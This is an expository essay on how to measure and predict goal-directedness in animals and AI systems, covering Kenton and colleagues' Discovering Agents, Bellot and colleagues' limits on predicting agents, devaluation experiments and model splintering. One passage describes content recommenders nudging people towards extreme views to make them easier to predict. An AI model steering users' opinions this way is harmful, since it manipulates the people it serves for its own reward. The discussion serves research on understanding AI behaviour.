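| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score with the true reward mostly falls as the goal gets larger, because more policies do well by accident. The other score stays high because the system always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this better than the true reward does. The highest-scoring goal is therefore not always the one that produced the behaviour. If somebody walled off the nearest squares, a planner with the true reward would go to the others, but a planner with the best-scoring function would have no reason to.

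In the first row, the search did worse than the true reward. The search can get stuck before it finds the best function, so its result is only a lower bound.

In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the policy choose some of its moves at random. With the true reward, the score was 2.4 when a tenth of the moves were random and 0.2 when half were. Even 2.4 is very low for a system that usually makes the best move, probably because the formula for *p*_β implies that mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward, whereas this system was as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else.

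Suppose half of a system's two-way choices have 1 unit at stake and the other half have 10, and it takes the better action 90 percent of the time in both. The best single β is about 0.26, which gives an average score of 0.23 instead of 0.37. Orseau's method gives a mistake the same probability however much is at stake, so it would treat the two kinds of choice alike.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, score a policy by how many times more likely it is to result from optimising a randomly chosen reward function than from picking actions at random. To estimate this ratio, they generate many policies each way and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier gives a 90 percent probability that a policy came from a reward function, the policy's score is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

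In small random environments, the most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies built from rewards did this less. But the approach failed a test in a simulated taxi game. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of the actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the classifiers still rated the policies about as goal-directed as before.

### The maze without cheese

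Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their first example is a mouse in a maze with no cheese. No strategy gets the mouse any cheese, so all strategies are equally good, and wandering can't be distinguished from searching. They say any mouse would then be goal-directed towards cheese under MacDermott and colleagues' definition.

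The formula gives a score of zero, however. If neither turn leads to cheese, both have the same expected utility, so every β predicts a 50 percent chance of each. A mouse that always turns left then scores ln ½ − ln ½ = 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score possible in that maze, so all mice in it are equally goal-directed. This is true, but it is only a minor problem if we read the score as evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues do. Watching a mouse in a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether it wants cheese, so a predictor has to test it in a maze that contains some.

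A stone that can't move scores zero for a similar reason. So does a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, if utility depends only on ending up in the hole. If utility also depends on how soon the mouse arrives and one way is shorter, the score can be positive. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on how the modeller sets up the problem.

More practically, they worry that a system may want something it can't get. A mouse that craves cheese but can't smell it will turn at random and score zero. They think a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues could help. It first measures what a system can do in controlled tests, then compares its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow. The same problem arises for language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure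 may reflect limited ability rather than the lack of a goal.

### Cheese, or this cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how anyone could tell a goal from a more detailed version of it. A mouse that goes for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, food in general, or cheese now but not tomorrow. Someone might want to win a tennis match, or to win it by a certain margin. Every goal has endlessly many refinements like these, and we can't use a recording to tell apart those that lead to the same actions.

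A predictor can still separate the versions of a goal that matter to them. Suppose a mouse has met only cheddar and always goes to it. "It wants cheddar" and "it wants any cheese" both score 0.69. A predictor who will only ever use cheddar doesn't need to tell these goals apart. Anyone else can put cheddar on one side and brie on the other, swapping them at random. If the mouse always picks the cheddar, the first goal still scores 0.69, but the second scores 0 because it gives the mouse no reason to prefer either side.

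This answer covers only a short list of rival goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that the problem also applies to means and ends. If a system's actions can affect a later result only through an intermediate state, its score for that state is at least as high as its score for the result. If the mouse can reach the cheese only through a certain doorway, it will look at least as goal-directed towards the doorway as towards the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an observer can find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the long-term result. But a high score for the doorway doesn't show that the mouse would go there if somebody moved the cheese.

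### Two mice

MacDermott's score applies to one decision-maker whose surroundings don't respond strategically. Rajcic and Søgaard consider two mice in the maze that can each smell the cheese and observe the other's decision. If each decision depends on the other, the causal diagram contains a loop, which the method doesn't allow. When one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

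The example's setup partly creates the loop. A real mouse can only react to what the other has already done, so listing the moves in time order removes the loop. The predictor can then treat the second mouse as part of the surroundings and score the first in the usual way. This works as long as the second mouse keeps responding as it did in the recording. The objection still holds if the second mouse learns to recognise bluffs, because the old score then no longer applies.

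Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to find goals inside systems. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks and gave the networks' raw weights to classifiers, which did no better than chance at telling which task each network had learned. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode their goals directly. But the weights determine what a network does, so running each network on examples from both tasks would probably have revealed which task it had learned. The experiment shows only that these classifiers couldn't identify the task from the weights.

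Despite their paper's title, they accept the scores as tools, provided that users state the model's assumptions and keep to suitable cases.

### How much the choice of classes decides

The switching triangle shows how much those assumptions matter. Orseau and colleagues first scored its run with goals that stay fixed throughout. A goal scored 92.14 and a rule 64.49, where lower is better, so the odds were about a trillion to 1 in favour of a rule. They then allowed the triangle to change goals, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. This changed only the list of descriptions, but the score for a goal improved to 30.30 and the odds became 700 trillion to 1 in favour of a goal.

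McGregor and colleagues point out that this method assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents from the start. They also see their theorem about deterministic policies as a challenge to the method, since every such policy perfectly fits some goal.

To illustrate the challenge with the circling triangle, suppose somebody adds a fifth goal, "keep going round this loop", under which each of the 25 moves is the single best move. With a weight of one fifth, this goal gives the run a probability of 1/5 × 1/26 = 1/130, which is a score of 4.87. The rule's score is 18.01, so the odds change from 290 million to 1 in favour of a rule to about 500,000 to 1 in favour of a goal.

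The new goal scored so well because somebody chose it after seeing the loop. A predictor who would have been just as willing to add a goal for any other loop should divide the weight among all those goals. If there were about 2.5 million of them, each would get so little weight that the new goal and the rule would score the same. The weights, like the goals, therefore need to be set before anyone looks at the recording.

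Changing the class of rules has a similar effect. The circling triangle used four of the 24 situations because the rules specify compass directions. If they specified turns instead, "turn right every time" would be enough, and 25 right turns in a row would score 8.09.

A predictor can avoid choosing a list of rules and goals by including every one that a computer could represent, each with a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its description in bits. Orseau and colleagues consider this but note that the rules then include every goal combined with a general planning procedure, which adds only its own length, *c* bits. The odds for a goal can therefore never rise much above 2^*c* to 1, however purposeful the system is. If the weights also count a program's computing time, goals gain an unfair advantage because the method doesn't count the time needed for planning. Orseau and colleagues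 suggest compensating by counting each goal's length twice, so the predictor still has to choose how to weight goals.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency depends on such choices. An observer has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables can count as causes, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. They call the choices arbitrary but suggest that one could choose by predictive power, as Dennett would. Someone trying to predict a system has a reason to choose this way. If the laser robot's owner might attach or remove the colour-inverting lens, for example, it makes sense to treat the lens as part of the surroundings.

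### What the recording leaves out

Even with well-chosen classes, a score covers only the situations in the recording. The circling triangle visits four of the 24 situations, so the class of rules has no data on the other 20. If the triangle meets a red balloon for the first time, that class gives each of the four moves a probability of ¼. The goals do make a prediction there, but they scored far worse than the rules on the recorded behaviour.

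Maximum entropy goal-directedness has the same limit. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend the rest of the run in different places.

Suppose the laser robot meets only blue and grey objects, and we attribute to it a goal worth 1 for firing at a blue object or not firing at an object of another colour, and 0 otherwise. It always takes the better action, so it scores 0.69 per object, the maximum. The robot also fires at white objects, so its score falls to 0.64 if one object in a hundred is white, and to 0.06 if a third are. A robot that didn't fire at white objects would also score 0.69 when it met only blue and grey ones.

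## Changing what an action leads to, and watching whether behaviour follows

Interfering with a system can reveal things that no recording of its ordinary behaviour contains. A predictor can change what an action leads to, or how much the system values that result, and see whether the action changes too. Suppose a rat presses a lever and gets food. If it presses in order to get food, it should stop once it knows that the lever delivers nothing, or once it no longer wants the food. If it follows the rule "press the lever whenever it is there", it will keep pressing in both cases.

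### Actions explained by their effects

A commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* wrote that the laser robot does not pursue outcomes, because its choices don't depend on how they would affect the future. If somebody replaced the laser with a sprayer of blue paint, every shot would add blue and the robot would keep shooting. The shots' effect on the amount of blue therefore doesn't help to explain why the robot shoots.

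The commenter then sketched a general criterion for an action *A* and some later fact *O*, such as whether an animal gets food. The dependence of *O* on *A* is what *O* would be for each action the animal could take, for example "the left lever gives food and the right lever gives nothing". The animal's choice is aimed at food to the extent that this dependence explains the choice. An experimenter could measure this by tossing a coin each day to decide which lever gives food, then showing the animal which lever it is. An animal that wants food should press the food lever on nearly all of 20 days, whereas one that always presses left will press it on about ten.

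This criterion rules out the trivial goal of doing exactly what one does. With that goal, the action is its own outcome, so the only dependence between them is "if the animal presses left, it presses left". That is true every day, so it can't explain why the animal pressed left today and right yesterday.

Wei Dai's planning robot, which believes that shooting always removes blue, is a harder case. The commenter proposed ignoring the robot's beliefs and asking how its action depends on what the action really does. By that standard, the robot has no goal about real blue objects, though one could say it has a goal about an imaginary world of coloured cells. This conclusion is useful for predicting what the robot will do to a hologram. It is less useful to an engineer who can edit the robot's model, because that edit would change the robot's behaviour, while the paint sprayer would not.

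Another commenter doubted that anyone could see such a dependence from outside. The criterion's author had planned two posts to make it precise but later said a draft of the first was "just no good".

### A definition based on experiments

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) formalised much the same idea. They defined an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, even though its size is optimal for stopping the water, because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

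They consider this an improvement on scoring goals against a recording, as Orseau and colleagues do, because a recording covers only what the system actually did. The rock's recorded behaviour fits its attributed goal perfectly. The method also has trouble with very simple systems. If a system makes a single choice between left and right, the description of its behaviour is already so short that attributing a goal can't shorten it.

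Kenton and colleagues' main example has one such choice. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. There is ice on the floor, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

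*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If the mouse goes left, its chance of getting cheese is 0.30, which is lower than if it goes right, so a mouse that wants cheese will go right. A mouse will also go right if it only wants to be in the right-hand square, has a reflex to turn towards the usual place of the cheese, or always goes right. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter can change *p* and *q* and give the mouse time to learn the new values.

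| Chance of going where it chose (*p*) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (*q*) | Wants cheese | Wants the right-hand square | Turns towards the cheese | Always goes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | Left | Right | Left | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | Left | Left | Right | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | Right | Left | Left | Right |

The third row is the most informative about the reflex. The ice there is so bad that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose, so a mouse that wants the cheese on the right must set off to the left. Moving only the cheese, as in the second row, doesn't distinguish wanting cheese from turning towards it. When both numbers change, as in the last row, the mouse that wants cheese sets off in the same direction as the one that always goes right.

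The size of the change matters too. If *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.6, going right still gives the better chance, 0.55 against 0.45. A mouse that wants cheese will keep going right, and an experimenter who tested only this change might wrongly conclude that it follows a fixed rule.

### The discovery procedure

To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The mouse's choice *D* affects its position *X*, which affects whether it gets the cheese, *U*. For each variable, they add a *mechanism variable*, written with a tilde, which determines how that variable responds to the variables that directly affect it. *X̃* is the slipperiness of the ice, *Ũ* is where the cheese tends to be, and *D̃* is the mouse's rule for choosing. If changing the slipperiness of the ice changes the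 mouse's rule, they draw an arrow from *X̃* to *D̃*.

The experimenter finds the arrows by testing, for every pair of variables, whether one directly affects the other. They hold all the rest fixed, vary the first and look for a change in the second. The mouse example has six variables, counting the mechanisms, and if each had only two settings, observing each variable under all the settings of the other five would take 6 × 32 = 192 experiments. Each experiment needs many runs because the outcomes are partly random. Kenton and colleagues note that quicker procedures exist, and that their approach suits software simulations, where experiments take little effort to run.

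Arrows into the mouse's rule show what it responds to, but not what it wants. The mouse responds to the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. To separate ends from means, the procedure cuts links and tests again.

Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin to decide where to put the cheese, so that the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting the cheese. A mouse that wants cheese then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, but a mouse that wants to be in the right-hand square still does. If a system still responds once a variable no longer affects the outcome, it values that variable for its own sake, unless the response fails the next test.

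In that test *p* = 0.5, so the mouse lands on either side at random whichever direction it chooses. If the experimenter moves the cheese and the mouse still changes direction, it isn't doing so for the sake of the result, because its direction no longer affects the result. The mouse with the reflex does this, so it fails the test. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that passes both tests *terminal*. The arrow starts from the mechanism of one variable, which is a utility, and points to the mechanism of another, which is a decision. Decisions and utilities linked by such arrows belong to the same agent.

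They prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. One is that every agent always takes the best available action given the changes. Another is that each agent chooses between equally good actions in a fixed order. Otherwise, a mouse on completely random ice might switch sides for no reason just as the experimenter moved the cheese, and look as if it had a reflex. A third is that the experimenter can impose any relationship between a variable and its causes. Real mice make mistakes, and real experimenters can't make every change, so in practice the result is statistical evidence about the few changes the experimenter made.

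### Whether the system can know about the change

If a mouse has learned to find cheese on the right and somebody then moves the cheese once without warning, the mouse will still run to the right, even though it wants the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes that the system can take into account when it settles on a policy from changes made afterwards. In a repeated version of the mouse experiment, a change of the first kind applies in every round, so the mouse can learn about it, while a change of the second kind applies in only one round, after the mouse has finished learning.

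When behaviour doesn't change, the system may lack the goal or may not know that anything is different, so the experimenter needs separate evidence of what it knows. This is easy with people, because the experimenter can tell them what has changed. With a mouse, the experimenter might check whether it treats the ice as slippery when it crosses for some other reason.

If the test allows time to learn, systems that learn without any foresight can also pass. Suppose a mouse repeats whatever brought it cheese most often in the past. When the cheese moves to the left, this mouse keeps going right, usually finds nothing, and gradually switches, so it passes. A mouse that worked out the consequences would switch as soon as it saw the cheese being moved. The goal of getting cheese can be used to predict the settled behaviour of either mouse, but it can predict the first run after the change only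 for the second.

### Whether a finished policy can pass

If somebody rewires a house's heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat is not an agent by their definition. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a thermostat that switched the heater on when the room was too warm, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent.

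Kenton and colleagues say the same of reinforcement learning, in which a training process adjusts a program's behaviour to earn more reward. If the program's actions have different effects during training, training will produce a different policy. After training, when the policy is frozen, it generally won't adapt. They accept that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they think simple agents do get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

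The goal "keep the room near 20" is a good guide to what next year's thermostat will do if the company starts selling it with reversed heaters, but a bad guide to what the thermostat already on the wall will do if somebody reverses the heater tonight.

A frozen program can still respond to some changes in what its actions lead to, however. If a policy is the full mapping from everything a system has observed to what it does, even a person never changes policy, because hearing that the lever has stopped working is just another observation. Kenton and colleagues' definition makes sense only with a narrower meaning, in which the policy is the rule for the decision at hand and the news about the lever comes from outside that rule. A finished program can receive such news too, as when a Connect Four program reads the number of discs needed for a win from its input and searches accordingly. It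 can switch to playing for five in a row without a change to its code, so it passes the test for that change. It would still fail if somebody blocked the board with a hand, unless its input also reported the obstruction.

A predictor therefore has to find out what must happen before the behaviour changes. The change may require a redesign, a period of practice, or only a message.

The test can also give different results for part of a system and for the whole. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring and an *actor* takes the action that the critic rates highest. If an experimenter changes what the actions do to the surroundings but holds the critic's ratings fixed, the actor carries on as before, so when tested alone it seems indifferent to the state of the world. If the critic can relearn, its ratings change and the actor's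 behaviour follows. Kenton and colleagues point out that a diagram showing only the critic as an agent would suggest that the system isn't trying to influence the world or its reward, although the actor and critic together are.

They also apply the test to a proposed safety measure. Systems that recommend content may nudge people towards extreme views, because people with such views are easier to predict and so easier to get clicks from. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would gain nothing by changing the real user. Whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If engineers fit it to past clicks, then a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations would change the model, and training on the new model would produce a different policy. By the test, the training process would then be steering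 people's opinions. The proposal's original diagram didn't show how engineers obtained the model, so readers couldn't use it to tell whether the proposal would work.

### Many routes to one result

Bennett's unity condition, that a goal must unite behaviours that have nothing else in common, is a similar test that doesn't require an experiment. When an animal meets it, we can use the goal to make predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow", which we could hardly make from physiology.

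Bennett first stated the condition as requiring that the animal does something that brings it food whenever it can. That is too strict because it leaves no room for mistakes, such as when an animal that catches flies snaps at a piece of bark that the wind blows past. Bennett therefore compares each situation with others that resemble it, given the animal's senses, and in which food really is available. The behaviour counts as food-seeking if it would probably have brought food in one of those situations, as snapping at fly-sized bark would.

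The condition also helps to choose between goals. When a monkey gives a warning cry, it may want its companions to believe that a leopard is nearby, or only want them to climb a tree. If the companions always respond by climbing, an observer can't tell which goal the monkey has. Bennett would count it as evidence for the first goal if the cries tended to make companions act on the news of a leopard, but didn't always tend to make them climb. That requires monkeys that respond to the news in several ways. Those already in a tree, for instance, might do better to stay there.

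A long list of rules could imitate this variety. Kaelbling and Rosenschein's block-pushing robot can get its block into room 3 in two quite different ways, by pushing it or by asking for help, but it wouldn't use a broom. Bennett's answer is to count what an animal *would* do in possible situations as well as what it has done, and to treat the justification for attributing goals as a matter of degree. An observer has records only of actual situations, but can find out about others by blocking the familiar routes and opening a new one.

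### Rats that go off their food

Psychologists have tested animals by changing the value of an action's result. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then made either the earned food or the free food unpleasant, depending on the rat, by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Afterwards, all the rats could press the lever again, but it delivered nothing.

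Rats that had learned to dislike the food they worked for pressed less than those that had learned to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference. Because the lever gave no food during the test, the rats couldn't have learned from pressing it that it now led to food they disliked. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. The mouse that only repeats what worked before would fail this test, although it passes the test used by Kenton and colleagues.

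The result depends on how long the rats have trained. Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500. After the food became unpleasant, the first group pressed less, but the second kept pressing much as before, which psychologists call a habit. "It presses to get the pellets" was a good guide to what the first group would do but not the second, even though the lever, the food and the rats' reason for learning to press were the same. A goal description that has passed the test can therefore become inaccurate with further training, without any visible change.

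Laboratory evidence that long training has the same effect on people is surprisingly weak. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (Sanne de Wit and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to make people's behaviour less sensitive to devaluation by training them for longer. Two of the attempts repeated the one published experiment that had found such an effect. People do seem to have plenty of habits, and the experiments may have failed to produce them because a few days of pressing buttons is little compared with years of driving the same way to work, and because volunteers tend to pay attention. Still, the rat experiments are not enough reason to assume that a person who has done something many times has stopped caring about the result.

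### The wasp and the cricket

The digger wasp *Sphex* is a well-known example of an animal whose behaviour looks intelligent until someone interferes. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, inspects the burrow, and then drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual version of the story, the experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never took the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless repetition, and Dennett has used the wasp in discussing free will.

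Fred Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex Story*, traced the anecdote back to the nineteenth-century naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre and found that the retellings leave out half of what Fabre reported. Fabre did see a wasp repeat the inspection about forty times. But when he tried the experiment on another colony, the wasps stopped inspecting after two or three repetitions and pulled the cricket directly into the burrow, so predictions based on the famous rule would have been wrong for them.

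Even the wasp's repeated inspections are weaker evidence for a blind rule than they seem. Moving the cricket doesn't change what an inspection achieves. If the wasp inspects to find intruders or a blocked passage, checking again would make sense, because something may have gone wrong in the burrow while she was fetching the cricket. A better experiment would change the effect of inspecting, for example by giving her a burrow she can see into from the entrance. If she still went in every time, the rule would have more support.

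### What each intervention can show

The thermostat responds when an open window cools the room but not when somebody reverses the heater, so the test's result can depend on the intervention chosen. The table lists the main interventions, starting with the open window.

| Intervention | If the behaviour changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Disturb the result, but leave the action's effect alone | The system responds to the disturbance, which both a rule and a goal can explain | It may not sense the disturbance, or may not be working towards that result |
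| Change the action's effect and allow practice | The system and its learning process together work towards the result, perhaps without foresight | It may lack the goal, have learned nothing about the change, or still have the same best action |
| Change the action's effect and show the system before it acts | It uses this kind of information about effects, though perhaps no other kind | It may follow a rule, or may not have understood |
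| Make the result unwelcome, then test without delivering it | It acts on the current value of the result, at least after this much training | It may act from habit, or may still want the result |
| Make the action useless, then move the result | It probably reacts to signs of the result by reflex | This fits a goal, but also a rule that ignores the result |
| Retrain or redesign the system for the new effect | The process that made it works towards the result, though the finished system may not | The process may aim at something else, or the old behaviour may still be best |

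## Judging whether a goal will still predict in new conditions

An experiment that changes what an action leads to tests a goal description only under that particular change. People predicting a system often have to decide in advance whether the description will hold under a change nobody has tried.

### What an abstraction can answer

John Wentworth's *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* describes abstraction as throwing away information while keeping reliable answers to some questions. A street map of New York leaves out potholes and water mains but still shows how far Times Square is from the Met. Someone planning to dig there also needs a map of the water mains. An engineer who treats a group of transistors as a logic gate ignores the difference between 0.01 and 0.02 volts, because both count as zero. The engineer's predictions are right except in the rare cases when the wires are too noisy.

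A goal description is also an abstraction. One problem Wentworth sets for a theory of abstraction is to determine, from how a map was made, which questions we can use it to answer. An observer who has watched the laser robot only among pure blue and mid-grey objects could include those conditions in the description: "It fires at blue objects and no others, provided everything in view is pure blue or mid-grey, every blue object is solid, and nothing covers the camera."

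Sometimes a prediction changes the conditions it depends on. Wentworth's example is a traffic map that recommends a quiet route, which fills up because so many drivers take it. Wentworth suggests recommending different routes to different drivers at random. Predictions based on goals can also change the conditions they depend on. Suppose a delivery cart has always arrived by noon, and it stops for anyone in its path. If people learn this and start stepping in front of it, the cart will be late, though its goal and program haven't changed.

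### When a concept splits

The observer of the laser robot could also keep the goal and ask what counts as a blue object in the new context, but there may be no single answer. Stuart Armstrong calls this problem *model splintering* and discusses it in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). According to *Reward splintering for AI design*, most descriptive labels, such as "happiness" or "human being", stand for collections of features that usually occur together. Splintering happens when the features no longer occur together and the label applies less well.

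In the laser robot's first room, every blue object looks blue to a person, gives the camera a blue value above 180, and burns when the laser hits it. Elsewhere, an object may have only some of these features. White gauze gives a high blue value but doesn't look blue, and a hologram looks blue but doesn't burn. A navy uniform, with RGB values of (0, 0, 128), looks blue but gives a blue value of only 128, so the robot won't fire at it. "It destroys blue objects" could therefore mean several different goals, and the observations from the first room fit all of them equally well.

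New distinctions don't always cause this problem. If the observer starts to distinguish round blue objects from square ones, the three features still occur together in both kinds, and the prediction stays the same.

A predictor can therefore anticipate splintering by listing the features that have always occurred together and asking which of them might separate in the new conditions. This doesn't require knowing which feature the system responds to, but it gives only a warning. Getting a prediction requires testing the system where the features differ or reading its program. The list is also limited to features the predictor has thought of, and few people would have thought to include the absence of a colour-inverting lens on the camera.

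Armstrong hopes that engineers can program AI systems to extend their goals much as people do, with human feedback where useful. Someone predicting such a system would also have to predict the feedback.

### A known goal and an unknown world model

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can conclude about a system in a favourable case. The observer already knows the system's goal, so doesn't have to infer it from behaviour, and knows how often each possible decision led to each result in training. The observer doesn't know the system's world model.

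The paper assumes that the system acts as if it had a causal world model, which specifies how each variable depends on the others and on unobserved factors. The system always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under this model. It is also *grounded*, meaning that for every decision, its model gives each result the probability that result had in training. The main theorem covers a *shift* in which somebody fixes a variable at a certain value, regardless of what normally determines it, and the system takes this into account.

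Their example is a medical AI that tries to make as many patients recover as possible. It chooses between two treatments, A and B. Each patient's blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and the training data are as follows:

| | Pressure 0 (60% of patients) | Pressure 1 (40% of patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | A third recover | Half recover |
| Treatment B | A third recover | All recover |

Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who all take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both reproduce the training data exactly but lead to opposite choices for these patients, even though B did at least as well as A in both groups.

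| | Expected recovery with A and the drug | Expected recovery with B and the drug | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second world model | 80% | 40% | A |

The models agree about the 40 percent of patients whose pressure was 1 anyway, since the drug changes nothing for them, but disagree about the other 60 percent. Something unobserved, such as fitness, may affect both a patient's blood pressure and response to treatment, so these patients might respond differently from the first group even after the drug gives them the same blood pressure. In the first model, A would cure none of them and B two-thirds. In the second, A would cure all of them and B none. Nothing in the training data shows which model the AI has.

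The prediction would be easier if nobody told the AI about the drug and it chose one treatment for everyone. It would choose B, which cured 60 percent of all training patients, compared with 40 percent for A. Before using the theorem, a predictor needs to know whether the system will find out about the change.

### How familiar the new conditions have to be

We can get the general bound by considering the worst case. Let *q* be the share of training patients whose pressure was already 1, and let *a* and *b* be the recovery rates for A and B among those patients. Suppose that neither treatment affects blood pressure. Once everyone takes the drug, B must cure at least *qb* of all patients, even if it fails for everyone whose pressure the drug changed. A can cure at most *qa* + (1 − *q*), if it works for all of those people. The AI is therefore certain to prefer B if

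*qb* > *qa* + (1 − *q*)

which is the same as

*b* − *a* > (1 − *q*)/*q*

In the example, *qb* is 0.4 and the right-hand side of the first inequality is 0.8, so B's advantage over A in the AI's model could be as low as −0.4. The same calculation with the treatments swapped shows that A's advantage over B could be as low as −0.8. Neither treatment is certain to be better, so the observer can't rule out either.

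With *q* = 0.4, only 40 percent of the training patients had a pressure of 1, and no recovery rates would have let us predict the choice. B's lead would have to exceed 150 percentage points, and two rates can't differ by more than 100. If two-thirds of the training patients had a pressure of 1, a lead of more than 50 points would be enough. If 90 percent did, B would need a lead of just over 11 points, and at 99 percent about 1 point. The more often the new condition occurred in training, the less one decision has to outperform another before we can predict the choice.

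Bellot and colleagues prove that this bound is tight. Whenever the inequality fails, there is a world model that fits the data and in which A is at least as good as B, so no analysis of the same data could rule out A. The bound becomes looser if the AI sees something else about the patient before choosing, such as a test result. In the worst case, everyone whose pressure the drug changed would also have that test result, and the AI's estimate for such patients would depend heavily on people unlike those in the data.

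Training in several environments can narrow the range. Suppose everyone in the new hospital takes the blood-pressure drug and eats a low-salt diet, and only 30 percent of the original patients matched them in both blood pressure and diet. If the AI also trained at a hospital where everyone took the drug and 90 percent ate the diet, the observer can use that hospital's data, with *q* = 0.9. A lead of just over 11 points is then enough again.

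At the other extreme, the AI and the observer may know only that something about patients' blood pressure will be different. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then can't rule out any decision, no matter what the training data are. B's advantage could be as low as −1, meaning that A cures everyone and B cures nobody.

The observer can do a little better with some data from the new conditions. Suppose 90 percent of the patients at a hospital for older people have a pressure of 1, but nobody knows why. For patients with that pressure, the paper's lower bound on B's advantage is −0.55, and its lower bound on A's advantage is still −1. This second bound isn't tight, so the AI may be predictable even when the calculation doesn't rule anything out.

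The results also change gradually when the assumptions are only roughly true. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment can be off by up to 0.1 in total variation (a standard distance between probability distributions), B's advantage could be as low as −0.55 instead of −0.4. The AI might also pursue its own idea of health instead of the measured one. If the two agree in at least 90 percent of the cases where the measurement indicates health, the lower limit is −0.64. If we know nothing about how the two are related, the lower limit returns to −1.

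An engineer who knows how the AI represents causes, however, can rule out decisions that someone with only the recorded behaviour cannot. If the AI's world model correctly implies that nothing unobserved affects both blood pressure and recovery, patients whose pressure the drug sets to 1 should respond like those who had that pressure anyway. B would then cure all of them and A would cure half, so the AI would choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that even a weaker assumption of this kind gives tighter bounds.

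### What competence at many goals implies

Bellot and colleagues assume that a world model guides the system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a system must have one to be sufficiently good at many tasks.

The theorem is about an agent that takes instructions, such as a maintenance robot told to repair a machine or, failing that, to find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in sequence. The theorem assumes that, for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If δ = 0.2 and an ideal robot would succeed 90 percent of the time, this one has to succeed at least 72 percent of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent always sees the complete state of its surroundings, has at least two actions, and does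 not choose at random. The surroundings must have finitely many states, the agent must be able to reach each state from any other, and its actions must have the same probabilities of success at all times.

Under these conditions, anyone who knows how the agent acts under each goal can calculate what its actions lead to. Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. For *n* > 1, the error in the calculated probability is at most

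√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *P* is 0.7 and δ is 0.2, this is about 0.23 at a depth of 11, 0.07 at 101 and 0.02 at 1,001.

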